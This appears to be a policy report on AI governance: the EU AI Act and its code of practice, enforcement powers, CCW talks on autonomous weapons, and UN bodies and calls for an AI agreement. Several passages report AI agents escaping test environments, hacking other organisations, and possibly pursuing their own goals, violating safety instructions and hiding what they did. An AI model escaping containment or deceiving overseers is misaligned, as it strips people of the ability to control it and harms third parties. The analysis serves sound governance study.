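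Supporters reply that a framework convention is supposed to start this way. Governments adopted the ozone convention first and added precise limits about two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The AI convention's preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues, which could bind only the states willing to go further. Individual governments can also strengthen the treaty without negotiation by choosing Norway's option for private companies. Formal amendments are much harder because every party must accept them, so the explanatory report describes them as mainly for minor changes.

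The ozone case is an encouraging but unusual precedent. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the same year governments signed the convention, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. The Council of Europe has moved more slowly. Its protocol to modernise a 1981 data protection treaty opened for signature in October 2018 and, more than six years later, still lacked the ratifications it needed.

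Later protocols could plausibly strengthen remedies, reporting or the rules for companies, since these are human rights questions on which the signatories broadly agree. Limits on the most capable models would be harder to add, because the Council of Europe cannot deal with defence and China did not take part in the negotiations. China could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every party agreed to invite it. Some governments and campaigners want a convention negotiated at the United Nations, which would at least be open to China from the start.

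## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

When the EU ratified the AI convention, it promised to apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. Companies in all 27 member states must comply with the Act, and regulators can fine those that don't. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Smuha contrasts this binding law with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere.

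### Law without ratification

The Act's force comes from the EU's founding treaties, in which the member states agreed that the European Parliament and their own governments, meeting in the Council, could pass laws that bind them all. The governments usually decide by a weighted majority, so a law also binds the states that voted against it. No state can attach a reservation.

The Act is a regulation, like Europe's grid codes, so it applies directly in every member state without needing a national law (EU-OSHA, 2024). It also covers companies based outside the EU if they sell AI systems or models there. It does not cover AI used exclusively for defence or national security.

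The EU can also amend the Act much faster than states can usually amend a treaty. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a package of changes in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026. By contrast, Switzerland's amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety would have needed 58 ratifications. But lawmakers can loosen a law just as quickly, and the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to start.

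### When software for a power grid is high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Among the AI systems it allows, those it classes as high-risk are subject to the strictest requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because the Act lists its intended use. The listed uses include serving as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

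The company that supplies such a system will have to:

- identify and reduce its risks throughout its life;
- use suitable data to train and test it;
- keep technical documentation and design the system to record what it does;
- give operators clear instructions and enable people to oversee the system and override it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack;
- monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

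Suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance before sale. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, gives two main reasons for the postponement. The technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The standards are voluntary, but a supplier that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

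Suppose that a company sells software to help a grid operator keep supply and demand in balance. Whether the software is high-risk depends on what each part does. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples, several of which could be features of the same product:

| What the software does | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts electricity demand | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
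| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk | No direct link to harm, although errors can affect grid stability |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | Not high-risk | One precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdowns | High-risk | It supports critical functions |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | Not high-risk | It only adds to the information behind a decision |
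| Looks for intruders on the grid's communication network | Not high-risk | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, because software that supports an operator's decision usually also leaves the operator to check its output. A supplier could probably move its product out of the high-risk class by rewriting its description. The July amendments make this easier in one respect, because whether a component has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and optimising performance does not count as a safety function.

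The draft's reasoning on outage warnings is also incomplete. It points out that a false warning would not cause an outage, but does not discuss the system's failure to warn of a real problem. Operators who rely on the system could then overlook a failing grid, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003.

The draft guidelines give no example of software that switches lines or power plants by itself. Such software would probably be high-risk, because the amended definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, whatever its stated purpose. The law firm McCann FitzGerald nonetheless describes the guidelines in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* as a "narrow gateway" to the high-risk class.

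Even after December 2027, a grid operator may be able to buy high-risk software that does not meet the new requirements. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without extra obligations as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppliers update AI software often, so many will lose this protection, but the rule also gives them a reason to delay a redesign that would make a product safer.

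### The duties for the most capable models

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can add other models based on their capabilities or number of users. This power partly answers the objection that a fixed computing threshold misses models that become capable through more efficient training.

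Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not specify which tests are good enough, how much risk is acceptable or how many days count as undue delay.

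A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, governments and campaigners. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the chapter promise to write a safety framework, apply it to each model and send the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

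The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to send a first report after learning that its model may have been involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents nor the Paris Call sets such a deadline.

### Signing is voluntary, complying is not

Signing the code is voluntary, but every developer covered by the Act must meet the legal duties that the code addresses. Signing and following the code is one way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

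Unlike following an official technical standard, following the code does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. However, the Commission must take account of promises made under the code when it sets a fine. Until July 2026, the Commission could also have given a code general validity across the EU by a formal decision, but the amending law removed that power on the ground that codes have only limited legal effect.

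The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had more than two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's requirements. The second complaint has some basis, because the Act does not contain the code's reporting deadlines or most of its procedures. But useful guidance on a vague duty has to be more specific than the duty, and Meta could still propose its own way of complying.

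This arrangement avoids a weakness of the Seoul commitments, which did not bind companies that had not signed them. However, it is less open to public scrutiny, because signatories give their full safety frameworks to the AI Office and generally publish at most a summary. Mistral signed the code, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. Outsiders cannot tell from the lack of a full published framework whether Mistral is breaking its promise under the code.

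### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the developers had binding duties, but the Commission could not punish violations. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the main rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase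 it.

Even a fine of this size may not deter a company in a close race. If delaying a release would cost €500 million, and the company expects a 50% chance of a €600 million fine, the expected fine is only €300 million. The power to keep a model off the European market may matter more. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to do this as an urgent interim measure, before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

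The same regulation allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record its tests, so that the developer cannot see what the Commission is looking for. The Commission can do this without being invited, whereas METR's investigators needed an invitation after the break-in at Hugging Face.

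The Commission's AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Before they took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They supervise developers that can pay far more for the same skills. The Commission can hire independent experts, but it has to consider whether they have worked for the developer in the past year, and most people who understand frontier models have ties to the companies that make them.

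### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Under a purely voluntary scheme, it would have had only what the companies chose to provide.

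Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. She was speaking to the Act's panel of independent scientists, which the Commission had called to a special meeting on loss of control.

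On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). About five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not fined either company or accused either of a breach. OpenAI had by then twice paused training and rewritten its safety rules, so most of the changes to its conduct came before any European decision.

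The Commission may also find that the Act does not cover what happened. Article 2(8), which ETO AGORA reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before their release. According to the Act's preamble, this exclusion applies to companies developing products as well as academic scientists. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them.

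People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this view because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. But Article 2(8) limits the scope of the whole Act, including Article 55. A court could reconcile the two articles by holding that the duty to consider risks from development begins only once a model is on the market.

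Much therefore depends on which models the companies were testing. If a model was already on sale in the EU, the test took place after release, and the exclusion would not apply on its plain wording. Internal use can also bring a model under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. This would help the Commission more in a case about agents that write a company's software than in one about agents that were taking a test.

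Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, so their accidental escape fits this definition poorly, even though they reached Hugging Face's real servers.

OpenAI could also object that the attack happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines. This defence might fail because the duties already applied. The Commission could avoid the argument by focusing on any weaknesses in risk assessment that continued after 2 August, or on any misleading answers to its requests.

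On the text alone, the companies seem to have the better argument for models they had not yet released or put to use. If they win, the Act will have much the same gap as the Council of Europe's convention, for the same kind of incident. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified whether the Act covers escaped models as the question the case raises. The EU could close the gap by amending Article 2(8), but governments that have just loosened the Act to help industry may be reluctant to regulate research.

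### Do European rules spread through the market?

Supporters of the Act often argue that it will raise standards far beyond Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Companies that want European customers have to follow EU rules, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply.

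The argument is plausible for safety testing, because a developer normally trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If the developer tests whether the model can help someone make biological weapons to satisfy the AI Office, American users also benefit from any fix. The argument is less convincing for labels on AI-generated images, which a company can switch on in one country and off in another.

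Some companies have behaved as the theory predicts. OpenAI wrote a single governance framework to meet both California's law and the EU code, and most of the leading American developers signed the code even though the US government objected to it. But the Future of Life Institute found gaps in companies' newer frameworks, so European law may have spread documentation more widely than safety measures.

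Companies can also treat Europe separately. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its image-processing models from the EU, and Apple delayed several AI features there. These cases show that a large company will sometimes give up or delay European sales instead of changing its product for everyone. Neither case is good evidence about the AI Act itself, because Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules.

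Other governments have borrowed from the Act selectively. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk class, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) finds that the largest powers still enforce their rules differently. The EU concentrates on compliance before sale, China combines registration with administrative control, and the United States relies mostly on action by sectoral agencies after harm has occurred. A company that operates in all three has to prepare different evidence for each.

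The United States has also pushed back. Its mission to the EU objected to the draft code in April 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. This pressure was probably not the decisive reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the standards were late. The EU also kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, although those rules fall most heavily on American developers and would have been the obvious ones to delay in response to US pressure.

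A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would test the EU's resolve more directly, because it would invite retaliation against European exports that have nothing to do with AI. The threat of retaliation might lead the Commission to settle for binding promises from the companies, which the Act also allows. These could still improve safety if they were specific and the AI Office checked that the companies kept them.

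Market access gives the EU the most influence over models that companies want to sell there. The leading developers also have more capable models that they have not released. If one of them used such a model only in its American offices, the company would lose no sales if the model were kept out of Europe, and the Commission would have little basis for demanding to see it.

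## Negotiations on autonomous weapons

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention covers military AI, so governments discuss it elsewhere. Since 2014 they have held talks on autonomous weapons, which can find, choose and attack a target without a person approving the strike. These talks are the longest-running attempt to agree international rules on a high-risk use of AI. They have produced plenty of agreed text but no binding rules.

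### A forum where any state can object

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. It is a framework convention, so the rules on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, are in separate protocols, and states choose which protocols to accept. The most encouraging precedent is a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because governments banned those weapons before any army had used them widely.

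The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state formally objects. One state can therefore stop the other 127 from adopting a protocol, even though it would be free not to join. The rule also applies to procedure. In March 2022, Russia's objections to the agenda forced the experts to meet informally. In November 2025, the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The meeting's president said that his nomination had depended on a shortened format, and delegates skipped the general debate.

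A protocol might affect even states that do not join it, so a state may want to block one rather than ignore it. A ban can make a weapon disreputable, and courts may later treat the ban as evidence of customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaty. Turkey was worried enough about this to object to the word "must" in a non-binding report in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that the word reflected only duties each state already had and that Turkey was not accepting the text as customary law.

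### From guiding principles to a draft text

The talks began as informal meetings, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the group's reports. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, under which international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) applies fully to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon.

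Governments then proposed two kinds of agreement. In 2022 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted a paper on "principles and good practices" (Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). A year later, 14 mostly Latin American states submitted a draft protocol that would bind the states that joined it (Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). In November 2023 the parties asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that allowed both groups to work on one text.

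In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate an agreement based on that draft, and a year later the number had grown to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of all parties to the convention.

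The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the final text as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

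### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. The first would prohibit the autonomous weapons whose use is most likely to break the laws of war, and the second would restrict all the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting those laws, has set out a detailed version. For weapons in the second tier, the ICRC (2026) would limit the duration, scale and area of an operation, and allow these weapons to be used only where no civilians are present.

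The experts' draft of July 2026 adopted parts of this approach, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes:

| Issue | ICRC proposal | Experts' draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibit | Prohibits use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require |
| Weapons that target people | Prohibit | No specific prohibition |
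| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | No such limit, although an earlier draft had one |
| Human role | Supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off | Human judgement and control, with specific measures |

The biggest gap is the lack of a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers are not allowed to attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor that can recognise a person might not recognise either condition. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It also warns that police forces and armed groups could acquire them.

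This prohibition would probably also require armies to give up the most. In Ukraine, drones hunt individual soldiers, and both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer the drones. A drone that can finish an attack by itself is much harder to stop by jamming.

### Would the rules cover the Harop?

The Harop is an Israeli drone that can circle over an area for hours before crashing into a target with its warhead. An operator can choose the target through a video link, or the drone can home in on radar signals by itself. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition.

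In 2018 China proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody could stop once it had started and that learned from experience. That definition would have excluded the Harop and practically every other existing weapon. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) instead describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The Harop fits this description, even though a person tells the drone beforehand to look for radars and the aim is to destroy equipment rather than to kill.

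Some delegations wanted the definition of an autonomous weapon to depend on the weapon's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer could then have described the Harop as a remote-controlled drone with self-guidance as a secondary feature. The experts did not adopt the delegations' proposal. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that only a system's capability matters, so the Harop would meet the definition even if its operator chose every target.

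The chair also explained that the definition excludes weapons that can attack only a specific group of targets chosen by the people planning the attack. A missile that can only attack one formation of ships, already identified by officers, is probably outside the definition. A Harop drone programmed to hit any radar of a certain type in a valley is inside it, because the drone selects which radar to attack.

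A weapon that meets the definition may still be legal. Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could send the Harop against military radars if it respected the other limits. It could not send a similar drone to hunt for buses carrying troops, because a bus might be carrying civilians again by the time the drone struck. Without the limit on targets, the army would have to rely on the general rules that protect civilians.

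Compliance with any of these rules would be difficult to check. To an outside observer, a strike that an operator approved can look the same as one that the drone chose. The July draft required the weapon's operation to be traceable, but the army that fired it would hold the records.

### UN votes and declarations on military AI

The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote over a few objections, but the resolution is not binding. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, and 166 voted for a second a year later. A third received 156 votes in committee in November 2025. It asked the CCW's parties to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States had supported the first two resolutions but joined Russia in voting against the third.

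Groups of governments have also endorsed declarations on military AI in general, which cover uses such as intelligence and logistics as well as weapons:

| Declaration | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
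| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The American declaration contains useful practical commitments, such as reviewing whether new weapons are legal, training their operators, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But states interpret these commitments themselves, and no outside body checks whether they keep them. Russia has not endorsed any of the four texts.

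In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the declaration, although it created no legal duties. Some governments are now reluctant to accept even voluntary limits, so a preference for soft law does not fully explain why major powers resist a treaty.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's parties met in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. During the meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters, but according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that count includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

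The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, the American delegate had said that further work would almost certainly need a mandate of several years, with more meetings each year. The Russian delegate said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war.

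The conference ran a day over schedule and ended in a compromise. The experts will draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". JURIST reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and that Stop Killer Robots considered the mandate diluted.

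The experts' task has advanced a little, from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. They have two years, one fewer than they had for the elements. But the parties will again decide by consensus whether to make it binding, so the United States or Russia can block that too.

The argument that existing law is enough is partly right. An army that releases a weapon whose effects it cannot limit already breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks. But that rule does not specify how reliable a target-recognition system has to be, or how long a drone may search before conditions on the ground have changed too much. The United States asked in September for more work on how existing rules apply, so it would find this hard to dispute. A non-binding text could supply much of this detail. A binding agreement would matter more for a rule that armies have a strong incentive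 to break, such as a ban on targeting people.

### Leaving the forum

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to limits on anti-personnel mines but not a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to separate talks, which produced the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. Norway did the same after the CCW's parties failed to start talks on banning cluster munitions in 2006, and governments adopted that ban in 2008. About 160 states belong to the landmine treaty and more than 110 to the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither.

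*Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* argues for a more inclusive forum, free of what it calls continued abuse of the consensus rule. The mine treaty shows what such a forum can achieve. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States followed many of its limits for years without joining. However, in 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

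A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem as the mine ban, but sooner. Many armies had decided they could manage without mines, whereas they expect autonomous weapons to become more important. A separate conference could probably agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the countries most likely to build them in large numbers would probably stay away, and their neighbours would hesitate to give them up. The ban could still restrict exports and components from the countries that joined.

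Even some supporters of binding rules want to stay in the CCW. At the September meeting, South Africa called for a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because the CCW includes states with very different military interests. Panama saw little value in more discussions without a mandate, and suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate in September would be a bare majority, if all of them agreed to use Article 8. But the conference would have to adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus, so a single state might still block the result.

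The Arms Trade Treaty is another precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Governments could likewise take the CCW experts' text to the General Assembly in 2028 and keep whatever the major powers had already accepted.

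That possibility also gives treaty supporters some leverage before then. Russia told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive, and India and South Korea warned against competing sets of rules. If these governments believe the majority will otherwise leave, they have a reason to accept a stronger text in Geneva.

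## Calls at the United Nations for a global AI agreement

The Geneva talks deal only with weapons. The United Nations discusses civilian AI, including the models behind chatbots and software agents, in separate bodies it set up in 2025. At the General Assembly's main week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But by early December, governments had not begun to negotiate a treaty on civilian AI.

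### Resolutions, a compact and two new bodies

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a proposal from the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. In July 2024 it adopted a proposal from China on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. Both resolutions passed without a vote, and neither created a legal duty. The United States and China each supported the other's resolution.

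That September the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wider statement on internet access, data and AI. In a speech a year later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". The Compact is a political agreement, attached to an Assembly resolution, and states do not ratify it. Its main result for AI was a promise to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, which a UN advisory body had also recommended. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the advisory body with shifting the discussion from principles to institutions. The advisory body did not go as far as recommending an international AI agency.

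The Assembly created both bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports on civilian AI, along with shorter briefs on new issues. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), these reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but are not supposed to tell governments which rule to adopt.

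The UN does not review or approve the AI panel's findings, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Without that step, the AI experts can write faster and more bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike because they never accepted them.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither it nor the panel has regulatory power, so they cannot inspect laboratories, demand documents or stop a release, and developers can ignore both without breaking any rule.

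### What the panel and the Dialogue produced in 2026

The panel wrote its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned AI could do catastrophic harm, either on its own or when used by malicious people.

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, examined the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said all three conditions had been present together in a real system that summer. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of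 control.

The brief gives two explanations with very different implications for an international agreement. One is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. If that was the whole problem, governments could largely solve it by applying existing security standards and checking that developers followed them. The more worrying explanation is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they did. Better containment might then work only until agents learned to plan around it, so governments would have to consider limiting training itself.

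The brief may also have a legal effect, although its drafters were not asked to produce one. Under customary law, the precautions a state owes its neighbours depend partly on the risks it knows about. The panel has now warned every UN member that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders, so a government that did nothing would find it harder to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

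More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *EJIL: Talk!*'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Guterres later said it was the first discussion of AI governance for 111 of the countries. The Dialogue produced little agreement on rules. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, but the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was the most consistent theme, and *Dialogue as Governance* considers it the subject most likely to lead to commitments.

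Many UN members therefore care at least as much about gaining access to AI as about restraining it. A safety treaty that needed their ratifications would probably have to offer them something in return. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals. A similar fund for AI could pay for computing power or for testing models in local languages.

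Guterres announced several voluntary schemes at the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence. According to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he asked companies to pledge to test any system a child can reach, prevent it from making sexual images of children and connect children in distress to human help. He also promised to submit plans for a Global Fund for AI. By then, more than 20 states had nominated training centres for a UN-supported network. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

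### The wording of the Call for Control

On the day the panel published its brief, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, as both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign.

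News reports made the Call sound stronger than it is. An AFP story in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), reported that leaders had "urged binding safety measures". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described a demand for binding international oversight by governments. The Call's text does not contain the words "binding" or "treaty", and it makes three requests.

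The first is for companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". AFP's description is probably based on the word "mandatory". But the sentence is addressed to companies and does not specify who would make the testing mandatory or what would happen to a developer that skipped it. Governments could treat it as a reason to pass a law, and companies as a request for stricter internal policies. Eight of the 20 countries are in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them.

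Testing before release would not have prevented the July break-in, which began during a test of dangerous abilities. The Call has no specific request about containing models while developers test them, although its introduction mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards.

The second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Like the Paris Call, the text sets no deadline for these reports and names no recipient.

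In the third, the signatories ask UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". A government could satisfy the request to explore by attending a few meetings and then deciding against the idea. The institution would be fairly ambitious, because it would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold. But governments would meet only after the threshold had been crossed, and the text leaves open who would measure this and whether the governments could order anyone to stop.

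An institution could publish standards or call meetings without a new treaty, but verification inside laboratories would be much harder without one. Governments that took the third request seriously would therefore probably end up discussing a treaty, although the Call does not propose one.

### A convention, a framework or a compact

| Proposal | From | Main content | Treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
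| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission, September 2026 | Testing, incident reports and possibly an institution | No |
| UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards | Singapore, September 2026 | Shared rules and institutions | Yes, but only as an option |
| Common legal framework | Türkiye, September 2026 | Common international law for AI | Suggested by the word "legal", but not specified |
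| AI Risk Management Framework | Guterres, November 2026 | Common tests, transparency and independent oversight | No |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, for agreement in November 2027 | Four guardrails based on human control | No |

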